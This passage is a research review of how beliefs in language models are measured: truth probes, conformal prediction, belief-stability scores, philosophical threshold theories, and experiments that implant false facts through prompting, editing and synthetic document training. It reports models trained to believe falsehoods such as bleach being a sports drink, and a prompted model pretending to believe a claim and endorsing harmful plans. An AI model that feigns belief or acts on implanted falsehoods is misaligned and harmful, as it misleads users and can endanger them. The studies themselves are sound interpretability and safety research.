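- **Labels that record the truth also record what the model has learned.** "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no reason to represent it as false.
- **The last token carries the verdict.** The network may not pass the information all the way to the end of the sentence.

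Their probe, sAwMIL, reads every token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" settles whether the statement is true, so a good probe should find no verdict in the earlier words. Training a detector for true statements takes four steps:

1. Put the activations of all of a statement's tokens into one bag, and label the bag instead of the tokens. A positive label means that at least one token carries the signal.
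2. Fit a linear classifier to the bags and use it to score every token in the positive ones.
3. Relabel a token as positive only if it scores among the highest and belongs to the part of the sentence that settles the matter, here "Latvia".
4. Fit a final linear classifier to the relabelled tokens.

The researchers trained separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither" in this way, then converted the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For "neither" examples such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", they generated names that follow the letter patterns of real ones and discarded any that exist.

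### When the probe withholds a verdict

The probe also needs a way to report that it can't decide, which differs from reporting that the model has no view. For this, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use conformal prediction, a method that replaces a single verdict with a set of labels the evidence can't rule out. For each label, they compute how poorly it fits:

misfit = [1 − (probability of the label − highest probability of any other label)] / 2

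Suppose the probe gives the Canberra statement a probability of 0.55 for "false", 0.35 for "true" and 0.10 for "neither". The misfits of these labels are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.725. To decide which are too high, the researcher computes the misfit of the correct label for every statement in a separate calibration set. The researcher keeps a label if more than 10% of the calibration misfits are at least as high as its own.

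| Label | Misfit | Calibration values at least as high | Stays in the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.40 | 25% | yes |
| True | 0.60 | 12% | yes |
| Neither | 0.725 | 6% | no |

With these invented percentages, two labels remain, so the probe gives no verdict. It also gives no verdict when no label remains. That would happen here if only 8% of the calibration values reached 0.40, because even the best label would then fit unusually badly. A two-way probe that picked the more probable label would have classified this statement as false.

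If the new statements resemble the calibration statements, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. This is an average over all statements, so the rate for a single topic may be much lower. The guarantee also doesn't cover false beliefs, because the dataset's labels record the truth rather than the network's beliefs.

### Results on 16 models

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. Their averages include the statements that the probe would have left unclassified.

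| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.963 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Medicines | 0.818 | 0.790 | 0.698 |
| Words | 0.896 | 0.723 | 0.868 |

The probe trained on cities did very well on cities but transferred worst to the other topics. Excluding statements on which the probe withheld a verdict raised the average score on new topics from 0.63 to 0.82 for probes trained on cities, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for those trained on words. Withholding seems to remove many of the errors, but it leaves some statements without a verdict.

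Two-way probes did much worse, even with conformal prediction added. In Llama 3 8B, most statements about invented cities scored within the normal range for true or false statements, so a difference-of-means probe confidently classified them as one or the other. A confident "false" from such a probe may therefore mean only that the model has no information about the place.

The directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, which supports the case against placing both on a single line. The researchers also shifted activations along each probe's truth direction just before the model completed a statement. With the new probe, the larger of two shifts affected the correct completion differently from a random completion in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. The count was 24 with difference of means and 40 with the two-direction method from *Truth is Universal*, so on this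 test the new probe is hardly better than the best older one.

The main weakness is that the "neither" examples pair one invented name with another, so the probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar names. A model can have detailed information about a musician and a record label without representing whether the musician signed with the label, and the datasets contain no statements of this kind. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation as substitutes for real ignorance.

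### Relabelling the unfamiliar

Someone who trains a two-way probe has to decide which side the "neither" statements belong on. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested how much this decision matters, using sAwMIL with the same 16 models and three topics. They first trained the probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they moved one group to the "true" side, retrained the probe, and counted the true statements it no longer classified as true, which they call retractions.

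| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about invented things | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Statements from well-known fiction | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random vectors | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The percentages are shares of all the true statements tested. For words, the probe first classified only about 70% of these as true, so the retractions covered nearly half of the statements it had first classified as true. Statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", caused far fewer retractions. Their activations lie further from those of factual statements, while the activations of statements about invented things lie close to those of factual statements.

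Dies and colleagues interpret the retractions as instability in what models treat as true. However, only the probe changed in this test, not the models, so the retractions more directly show that the probe's boundary depends on how the researcher treats unknown statements. For cities, the invented statements caused only slightly more retractions than random vectors. The effect for words may be large partly because the invented statements outnumbered the true ones in that dataset. But the fictional statements were almost as numerous as the true ones and still caused few retractions, so quantity can't be the whole explanation.

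In a second version of the test, the researchers changed the prompt instead. They put 100 invented or fictional statements before the question and asked whether a true statement was correct. With invented statements, the models stopped accepting 36.3% of the true statements about cities, 27.1% of those about medicines and 21.4% of those about words. Fictional statements had a somewhat smaller effect, between 18% and 26%. This version had no control with 100 irrelevant statements, so some of the effect may come from the prompt's length. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad later built a graded measure of belief stability on the three-way probe.

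### Stored facts and known facts

A verdict of "neither" doesn't show whether a fact is missing or just hard to retrieve. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish these cases from behaviour alone, so their method can test models whose activations aren't public. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, and sampled eight answers to each question about them.

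To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers show it the article up to the point where the answer appears. The model either continues the text or answers a question placed at the end. The fact counts as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers are correct on either task. To test whether the model knows the fact, the researchers ask four questions without the article: two differently worded questions about where Oasis first played, and two about who first played at the Boardwalk. The model has to pass all four. The researchers repeat these questions with "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

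| Profile | Stored? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

Among the 13 models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

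Failures on rare facts were mostly failures to recall facts the model had stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read articles and 99.5% of those from the most-read ones. It could directly recall 63% of the stored facts from the least-read articles and 85% of those from the most-read. Reversing a question also made recall harder, but when the model could choose from a list of answers, reversal made no difference or even helped. The models had evidently learned the connection even when they couldn't produce the answer.

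Part of the gap between stored and known follows from the rules, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes one test out of two, but as known only if it passes four out of four. A model that passed each test 92% of the time, independently of the others, would appear to store 99% of the facts but know only 72%. Real results are less independent, and some gap remains under a gentler rule. GPT-5 failed on 17% of its stored facts even when only the forward questions counted. The storage test may also help the model too much, since a long passage about Oasis narrows down the possible answers, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from the passage.

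When models trained to think before answering did so, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This difference is good evidence that the storage test detects something real. Calderon and colleagues suggest that failed recall may also explain hidden knowledge, such as correct answers that a probe ranked first but the model never generated.

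Failing the storage test doesn't prove that a fact was missing from training. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked this directly using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% of four-option questions correctly about things mentioned only once in that data, compared with 87% for frequently mentioned ones. A linear probe scored 84% at separating correct from incorrect answers about the rare ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had encoded rare facts it couldn't express. The conclusion is plausible, but 84% and 54% aren't directly comparable, as they acknowledge, because guessing would give about 50% on the probe's task and 25% on the questions.

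Asking a model to check its own answers works poorly on facts it had no chance to learn, which is where the check is most needed. The largest OLMo 2 model (32 billion parameters) judged its own answers correctly 80% to 84% of the time on material from its training data, but only 53% to 55% of the time on events after its release, which is close to guessing. For the later events, the researchers kept only questions that every model size consistently failed in open-ended form, so these were unusually hard. Still, a model's confidence that Australia's capital is Sydney is weak evidence that it ever learned anything about the capital.

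### A specific, repeated wrong answer

The storage and recall tests mark answers only as right or wrong. A model that outputs eight different wrong cities and a model that outputs "Sydney" eight times would get the same profile, but only the second seems to have a false belief. To find a false belief, a researcher has to predict the particular error it would cause and then look for it.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, test for a false belief in Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model. Python rounds numbers ending in .5 to the nearest even integer, but the model often behaves as if Python always rounded them away from zero. The researchers use diagnostic items, where the true rule and the suspected belief lead to different answers, and control items, where both lead to the same answer.

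| Item | Kind | Correct answer | Answer the belief predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| round(54.5) | diagnostic | 54 | 55 |
| round(55.5) | control | 56 | 56 |

The model gave the answer implied by the false belief in 61% of samples on diagnostic items, but it answered control items correctly 49 times out of 50. A model that was simply bad at rounding would have failed on both, so this pattern is strong evidence of a specific misconception.

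The same method could test whether a model believes that Sydney is Australia's capital. "Is Australia's capital on the coast?" is a diagnostic question, because Sydney is on the coast and Canberra isn't. "What currency do people use in Australia's capital?" is a control, because the answer is the same for both cities. Such questions matter because a model with no view might still say "Sydney" every time if it guesses the best-known city of any country. If it also names Toronto and Istanbul as the capitals of Canada and Turkey, a guessing habit explains its answers better than a belief about Australia does.

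Chauhan and colleagues report three shares for each test: answers that match the truth, answers that match the belief, and all others. The third share prevents the common mistake of treating any drop in belief-matching answers as progress toward the truth. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model to read "at most 7" as "less than 7" and then trained it further on unrelated tasks. In one run, the share of answers matching the misreading fell from 75% to 61%. Correct answers stayed at 4% to 5%, while other wrong answers rose from 20% to 34%, so the model had only become less consistent.

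Control items can also reveal a new error that replaces the old one. In another run, the researchers trained the model on answers from a version without the misreading. Its accuracy on diagnostic items rose from 3% to 88%, but its correct answers on the 50 control items fell from 37 to 23. When the limit itself wasn't in the list, the model had started to include the next number above it, for example by counting a price of 17 as "at most 16". A researcher who tested only the diagnostic items would have reported an almost complete correction.

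## Whether one probability can mark belief

Suppose researchers had solved every measurement problem discussed so far, and a probe returned the exact probability that a language model gives each statement, however they worded it. The probe might return 0.55 for "The capital of Australia is Sydney", 0.40 for Canberra and 0.05 for Melbourne. A researcher would still have to decide from these numbers which statement, if any, the model believes. Philosophers have long argued over whether people believe a statement when they give it a probability above some threshold, and most of the difficulties they raise also apply to models.

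The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* distinguishes full belief, as when someone simply believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria, from partial belief, which comes in degrees. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and usually treat it as a probability. The simplest link between the two is the Lockean thesis, which Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, trace back to John Locke. On this view, belief is a sufficiently high degree of confidence. Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, states it as a rule for rational agents:

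an agent believes *A* exactly when P(*A*) ≥ *r*, where *r* is above 1/2 and at most 1

### Lotteries and long conjunctions

The best-known problem for this rule is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If the threshold is 0.99, then under the rule a rational agent believes of each ticket that it will lose. The agent is also certain that one ticket will win. These 1,001 beliefs can't all be true. A threshold of 0.9995 removes the contradiction for this lottery, but the contradiction returns in a lottery with 10,000 tickets. Only a threshold of 1 avoids it for every lottery, and then an agent would have to be certain of everything it believes.

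The problem arises at the eleventh ticket, long before the last. The probability that tickets 1 to 10 all lose is 0.99, which just meets the threshold, but for tickets 1 to 11 it is 0.989. The agent therefore believes that each of the eleven tickets will lose, but not that all eleven will.

Ordinary beliefs have the same problem. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a model gives each of twenty independent statements a probability of 0.95. Under the rule, it believes all twenty, but the probability that they are all true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. With fourteen or more such statements, the conjunction is more likely to be false than true. This resembles the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that there must be a mistake somewhere.

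A threshold can therefore produce contradictory verdicts about what a network believes, even when the network's probabilities are flawless. A researcher who found such a contradiction couldn't tell whether it came from the network or the threshold, so tests of coherence should use the probabilities rather than the verdicts.

### Replies that keep a threshold

One reply is to accept that rational beliefs can be jointly inconsistent. This is fairly natural for someone who has written a long book and would be arrogant to claim that it had no errors. It is harder to accept for the lottery, where the agent can see exactly how the beliefs conflict.

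Another reply is that nobody should believe that a particular ticket will lose. As Staffel notes, someone who believed that would have no reason to buy the ticket and could throw it away. This reply threatens the Lockean thesis itself, because it makes belief depend on something other than probability. Staffel illustrates this with a case that the philosopher Lara Buchak uses. A bus hits your car at night. In one version, the blue bus company runs 90% of the buses in the area. In the other, the blue and red companies run half each, and an eyewitness who is 90% reliable says the bus was blue. The probability that the bus was blue is 0.9 in both versions, but Buchak argues that only the eyewitness's report makes it rational to believe that it was. Courts likewise often refuse to convict on statistics alone.

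A language model could similarly give "Antarctica" a probability of 0.72 for a place it had never encountered, just because Antarctica is the right answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about continents. It could also arrive at 0.72 from partial information about the place. The second case looks more like a belief about the place, but a probe that returned only the probability would score both cases the same.

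A third reply lets the threshold vary with the stakes. In *Rationality*, a rational agent has many beliefs that it drops when being wrong would cost too much, or when reopening the question would cost very little. A simple calculation shows how this could set a threshold. If acting on a statement gains *g* when it is true and loses *c* when it is false, acting pays on average when

*p* > *c*/(*g* + *c*)

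With a gain of 1, the threshold is 0.8 if the loss is 4 and 0.99 if the loss is 99. By this rule, a model that gave a probability of 0.95 to the claim that a drug treats insomnia would believe the claim in a quiz but not when advising a patient.

Setting the threshold by the stakes is sensible advice about when to act on a statement, but it makes "what the model believes" depend on the situation, and it isn't clear whose gains and losses should count. It also doesn't solve the lottery paradox by itself, because at any threshold below 1, a big enough lottery produces the contradiction again.

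### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps beliefs consistent by adding a condition to the Lockean thesis. A belief must be probable, and it must also stay probable when the agent assumes other things that are compatible with it. In the version that Staffel presents, a statement *A* is stable if

P(*A* | *B*) > 1/2 for every *B* that is consistent with *A* and has a probability above 0

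where P(*A* | *B*) is the probability of *A* on the assumption that *B* is true. There is a quick way to check this. The most damaging assumption rules out everything in *A* except its least probable possibility and leaves everything outside *A* in play. *A* is therefore stable exactly when each possibility inside it is more probable than all those outside it put together. The agent's strongest belief has to be stable, and its probability sets the threshold for the rest.

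In the fair lottery, "ticket 1 will lose" fails this test. If we assume that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins, the statement's probability drops from 0.999 to exactly 1/2. The only stable statement is that some ticket will win, so the threshold rises to 1 and the paradox disappears.

The table shows the results of the test for the three probabilities for Australia's capital. The last column shows the results of the same test after splitting each possibility in two, according to whether an unrelated coin lands heads or tails.

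| Strongest belief | Least probable possibility inside | Total outside | Threshold | Stable? | Stable with the coin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | yes | no |
| Sydney or Canberra | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| Sydney, Canberra or Melbourne | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |

All three beliefs are stable without the coin. In an early version of the theory, the agent adopts the strongest one, so this model would believe that Sydney is the capital on a probability of only 0.55. Leitgeb later made the choice among stable beliefs depend on context, including what is at stake and what the agent is attending to. The model might then believe only that the capital is Sydney or Canberra, so even with perfect probabilities and an exact theory, a researcher would still have to choose which stable belief to attribute to it.

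The coin example adapts an objection from Staffel, who uses a different case. Splitting each possibility by heads or tails halves the least probable one inside "Sydney" to 0.275, which is below the 0.45 outside, so the belief is no longer stable even though the coin toss has nothing to do with Australia. Branden Fitelson and Gerhard Schurz found the same problem independently. Schurz also proved that, for a threshold *t*, considering an unrelated question with at least *t*/(1 − *t*) possible answers always removes some of the agent's beliefs. At a threshold of 0.95, nineteen answers are enough.

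This objection is a particular problem for language models, because researchers have to decide which answers count as separate possibilities. Suppose the 0.55 for Sydney consists of 0.40 for the answer "Sydney" and 0.15 for "It's Sydney". If a researcher lists the two wordings separately, "It's Sydney" is less probable than all the non-Sydney answers combined, which total 0.45, so the model no longer counts as believing the answer is Sydney. Grouping answers by meaning fixes this case, but there is often more than one reasonable way to group them.

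Staffel also argues that the theory permits beliefs it should rule out. Suppose six lottery tickets have chances of winning of 0.5, 0.3, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. "Ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win" is stable, with a threshold of 0.8. The holder of ticket 3 may then believe that it will lose, at a probability of 0.89, while the holder of a ticket in the fair lottery may not believe that theirs will lose, even at 0.999. Leitgeb could reply that thinking about any lottery raises the threshold to 1. Staffel answers that attention and stakes would then explain which beliefs are permitted, and stability would add little.

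Others object that the theory permits too few beliefs. According to Douven and Rott, Rott had made this objection and argued that a similar theory by Lin and Kelly does much better. He compared the two by calculating how often each would let an agent with randomly chosen probabilities believe anything informative.

### Graded stability in language models

Dies and colleagues turn Leitgeb's condition into a graded score of belief stability. In their example, a model assigns the same probability to Paris being in France and to Oslo being in Norway, but also gives some plausibility to Oslo being in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is more fragile despite having the same probability.

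Their method has four steps:

1. Apply the three-way probe to every statement. The most probable label decides whether the model believes the statement ("true"), disbelieves it ("false") or suspends judgement ("neither").
2. Find the believed statement with the lowest probability of "true". That probability is the threshold, *t*.
3. Pair each believed statement *P* with every other statement *x* that the model doesn't disbelieve. Write the pair as "Given *x*, *P*", and use a second probe, trained on sentences of this form, to estimate P(*P* | *x*).
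4. Calculate the share of these assumptions under which the belief survives.

graded stability of *P* = (number of *x* with P(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of *x*)

Leitgeb's condition must hold for every assumption, so a single failure makes a belief unstable. Here, a belief that meets the condition for 880 of 1,000 assumptions scores 0.88.

The study covered 12 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and the same three topics as the earlier work with this probe. For Llama 3.1 8B on cities, the probe found 629 beliefs and 1,213 statements that the model didn't disbelieve, which gives 762,348 pairs.

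| | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stability | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Share of variation in stability that probability explains | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Models whose less stable beliefs moved more under challenge | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Median extra movement | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Lowest and highest threshold | 0.456–0.557 | 0.357–0.505 | 0.377–0.469 |

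The first two rows give the median across models. To get the second, Dies and colleagues fitted a smooth curve that predicts a belief's stability from its probability, then tested it on beliefs left out of the fit. More than half of the variation in stability remained unexplained. Some of that is surely noise, but not all, because the same beliefs tended to be more stable or more fragile than the curve predicted in different models. The unexplained parts were positively correlated for 99% of pairs of models, though the correlations were modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31. This shared pattern may come partly from the wording, since all the models were tested on the same sentences with the same kind of probe.

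The researchers then tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs with nearly equal probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each statement was true, and challenged its answer three times with replies such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" After each challenge, they measured how far the probability of the model's original answer had moved. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic (83.3%), the probability moved more on average for the less stable beliefs.

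The direction is consistent, but the effects are small. The median extra movement was between one and three percentage points per challenge. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one, and it included zero in the other 24. The measure counts movement in either direction, including when a model becomes more confident under challenge. The result therefore shows that less stable beliefs fluctuate somewhat more, not that models abandon them.

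The score also probably doesn't capture the kind of fragility in the Oslo example. If the Oslo belief failed only under the assumption that Oslo is in Sweden, its stability would fall by less than 0.001, because the test uses about 1,200 assumptions. Nearly all of these are about other places, many of them invented, and shouldn't affect a belief about Oslo. Yet the typical model's beliefs about cities failed to stay above the threshold under about 12% of the assumptions. The score may therefore mostly measure how easily extra text disturbs the probe's reading. This isn't quite what Leitgeb had in mind, but it could still be useful to know and might explain the link with conversational challenges.

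### A threshold set by the weakest belief

The rule for setting the threshold avoids an arbitrary number such as 0.95, but it can set the threshold too low. Because the probe chooses among three labels, the most probable label needs only slightly more than a third of the probability. A statement with 0.36 for "true", 0.33 for "false" and 0.31 for "neither" counts as believed, although the probe gives it a 64% chance of not being true. The threshold was below 0.5 in at least 20 of the 36 combinations, including all 12 for words. That is too low for the Lockean thesis, which requires a belief to be more probable than not.

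A low threshold also makes it easy for a belief to survive. Mistral 7B's threshold for medicines was 0.357, so a belief would count as having survived even if assuming *x* left it with a probability of 0.36 for "true" and 0.60 for "false". Its threshold was 0.510 for cities and 0.437 for words, so a probability of 0.45 for "true" would be enough for a belief about medicines or words but not for one about cities.

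Each of these thresholds depends on a single statement, the one with the lowest probability among those the probe accepted. Suppose a belief has probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.30 under five assumptions. If the threshold is 0.60, two of the five exceed it and the stability is 0.4. If the threshold were 0.40, the stability would be 0.8, even though the belief's own probabilities are the same. Testing more statements makes this worse, because each newly accepted statement can lower the threshold but never raise it. Setting the threshold at a low percentile of the accepted statements' probabilities would make it less sensitive to one odd case, but someone would have to choose the percentile.

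Dies and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is specific to the model, the topic and the probe. As one check, they estimated P(*P* | *x*) from sentences of the form "*x* and *P*", which moved nearly all the stability scores close to 1. The two methods still ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations between 0.71 and 0.81, and less stable beliefs moved more in 72% of combinations. Another classifier trained to separate the three labels gave broadly the same results as the original probe, but a difference-of-means probe gave weaker and less consistent ones. They conclude that a belief's relative stability is more reproducible than its absolute score. A stability score of 0.88 therefore means little without the method used to calculate it.

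The probabilities were also not quite coherent. In any combination, at most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all the laws that should connect the probabilities of *P*, *x* and "Given *x*, *P*". The typical correction needed to satisfy them was small, from 1.5 percentage points for cities to 6.2 for words, but even a small correction can move a probability across the threshold and change the stability score.

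Stability also has no direct connection with truth. Dies and colleagues point out that a model that kept giving a wrong answer against all evidence would have a very stable belief. Measuring stability could therefore help separate firm errors from weak guesses, since a false statement that is both probable and stable is a better candidate for a false belief than one that is only probable. The study didn't report results for false beliefs separately, so nobody knows yet how well this would work.

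### Degrees in place of a verdict

A researcher could instead report the probabilities and leave out the verdict. The lottery paradox then disappears, because a probability of 0.999 that each ticket will lose is consistent with certainty that one will win. The probabilities also preserve differences that a verdict hides. Suppose a model gives 100 false statements a probability of 0.6 and another 10 a probability of 0.99. It has 110 false beliefs at a threshold of 0.5 and 10 at 0.95. A reader who sees the probabilities can tell why the counts differ and choose a threshold that suits the stakes.

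But some tasks, such as counting a model's lies, require a yes-or-no rule for what it believes. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, argues that outright belief may have several roles in addition to credence. If so, a list of probabilities is incomplete. A single probability also doesn't show what it rests on, as the bus case illustrates, or how easily it would change. Stability scores are meant to measure how easily it would change.

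Reporting degrees of belief also requires a more accurate probe than reporting a verdict. A moderate error in the scores may not change the verdict if the statement is far from the threshold, but a reported 0.55 is wrong if the true figure is 0.65. Real probes have offsets and poor calibration, so precise probabilities may give a false impression of accuracy.

Suppose the model that gives Sydney 0.55 and Canberra 0.40 tells a user that the capital is Canberra. By the Lockean thesis with a threshold of 0.5, it has contradicted its belief and may be lying. With a threshold of 0.95, it has no belief about which city is the capital, so it hasn't contradicted one. The probabilities show only that it gave an answer to which it assigned a lower probability than Sydney. A researcher counting lies should therefore fix the threshold before looking at the results, and report how much the count changes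 under a higher one.

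## Tests on false facts that were trained in, prompted or acted out

If a probe gives "The capital of Australia is Sydney" a high score, researchers have no list of the model's beliefs to check that score against. Implanted facts are the closest substitute. Researchers choose a false statement, put it into a model by training or prompting, and compare the model's scores and answers before and after. They know which statement they put in, but not whether the altered model believes it or only repeats it. Cooney and colleagues warn that putting an implausible fact into a prompt is weak evidence of belief, because the model may not fully adopt it.

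### Three ways to implant a fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They sorted the facts into four grades by how hard they should be to believe.

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
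| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, then tried three methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that a model reads before the conversation), meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which adjusts selected weights so that, for example, the model completes a phrase about baking cakes with "450°F" instead of "350°F". For synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true. The researchers then trained the model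 on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

### Using a fact and defending it

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature even when nobody asks about it. Slocum and colleagues had models write code for a smart oven, answer questions about bakery safety, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. When the implanted facts were plausible, prompted and document-trained models usually relied on them in such tasks, while edited models mostly didn't.

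When challenged, document-trained models mostly kept to the false fact, while prompted models often dropped it. The researchers challenged the models by warning them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, asking them to find the errors in a text containing the implanted fact, and having another model argue against the fact for four turns. After the warning, for example, the document-trained model repeated that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly answered that it had failed.

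Training instilled egregiously false facts less firmly. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Testing the model only on physics problems would have suggested that it firmly believed the law.

Some of these results need careful interpretation. A judge model discarded ambiguous answers, so the published rates cover only clear answers. For events after the cutoff, the original model often favoured the false version before anyone implanted it, because the real events were surprising. Showing document-trained models search results that contradicted the implanted fact substantially lowered their apparent belief in it. This doesn't show that the belief was shallow, because search results supporting a false fact also strongly swayed the unaltered model, even though it had the right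 information.

### Two truth-probe tests

A model might pass all the behavioural tests because it has learned to act as if a fact were true, so Slocum and colleagues also examined its activations. They trained a standard truth probe on 200 statements that put things such as companies, artists and plants into the right or wrong category. They then used the probe to score each multiple-choice question about an implanted fact twice, once with the false answer and once with the original, true answer. They counted a hit only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the original as false.

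A probe that classified statements at random would get a hit a quarter of the time. A hit also means the false statement scored higher than the true one. A miss is less informative, because an offset can put both scores on the same side of the threshold without changing their order.

Document-trained facts had high hit rates, except for the most egregious ones. Prompted facts also had high hit rates, even though models often abandoned them when challenged. The probe may have been detecting what is true according to the text in front of the model, much as truth probes give high scores to statements that are true in a story. When the researchers added the warning about false training and ran the probe again, the hit rate fell more for prompted facts than for document-trained ones. This suggests testing probes both under neutral conditions and when the model is challenged.

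In a stricter test, they looked for any linear direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60, labelled by what is actually true, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each. Because the training data included other implanted falsehoods labelled "false", the probe could learn any feature that distinguishes them. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including prompted ones. Among the document-trained facts, it missed all the events dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five earlier events.

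The result is more impressive for the three earlier events. For events after the cutoff, the model had no record of what really happened, so its activations contained less that could mark the false version as false.

The probe may pick out an implanted falsehood because it detects traces of the training method, not because the model disbelieves the claim. Slocum and colleagues included implanted true facts partly to prevent this, and when they left those out, the probe caught more of the plausible earlier events. They also broke the probe's direction into features and found some that respond to hypothetical scenarios and others that respond to how ordinary something is. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than normal web text does, so the probe may partly have learned their style.

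### When a model only pretends

Behavioural measures can also indicate a belief that isn't there. An earlier Anthropic study of synthetic documents used four such measures.

| Measure | What counts as belief |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice without the truth | The model picks the false fact when the true one isn't an option |
| Multiple choice with the truth | The model picks the false fact over the true one |
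| Open question | The model's own answer implies the false fact |
| Weighing both versions | The model reasons about both and settles on the false one |

In an informal replication, a researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents asserting that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content. (The sugar actually helps preserve it.) The researcher also instructed a copy of the model without this training to pretend that the claim was true. This copy scored 100% on all four measures, higher than the trained model. It still scored about 100% when the prompt also included either a warning about false training or the true fact.

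One objection to testing the measures with an instruction to pretend is that they assume the model is answering sincerely. Similarly, adding hormones to a urine sample would fool a pregnancy test, but that wouldn't make it a bad test. The researcher accepted this objection for models in normal use. However, someone developing a new way to implant beliefs can't assume sincere answers, because models sometimes take a plain statement of an implausible fact as an instruction to pretend. The new method might then score well by getting the model to pretend.

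As a remedy, the researcher proposed testing a false claim that is dangerous to act on. A model that avoids causing harm might stop pretending to believe the claim when a user is about to get hurt, but it would not recognize the danger if it actually believed the claim. The researcher trained Llama on documents claiming that bleach is an effective sports drink, then asked it questions in which a dehydrated user planned to drink bleach. Of the versions tested, the one told to pretend endorsed the plan most often, but only 20% of the time.

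This result is inconclusive. Training on documents may fail to produce real belief, but the researcher thought it more likely that the training was too short. A reader pointed out that the trained model had also scored low on open questions and on weighing both versions of the fact, so it may never have learned it. The documents may also have been inconsistent. The reader suggested using a fact that is harmless by itself and dangerous only when combined with a particular plan.

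Slocum and colleagues got a clearer result from a similar test that compared document-trained models with a model told to pretend, in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the pretending model dropped the false fact much more often than the document-trained ones. The test seems able to separate pretence from something deeper when the fact is plausible. It can still fail, because some models give harmful answers even while treating a situation as fiction.

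### Training a model to believe its prompt

Training can also change how a model treats facts in its prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact placed in a marked slot before each document. They wanted a single model that would believe any new fact put in the slot. They counted an answer as showing belief if it relied on the fact and didn't cite the prompt as the source. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers showing belief rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

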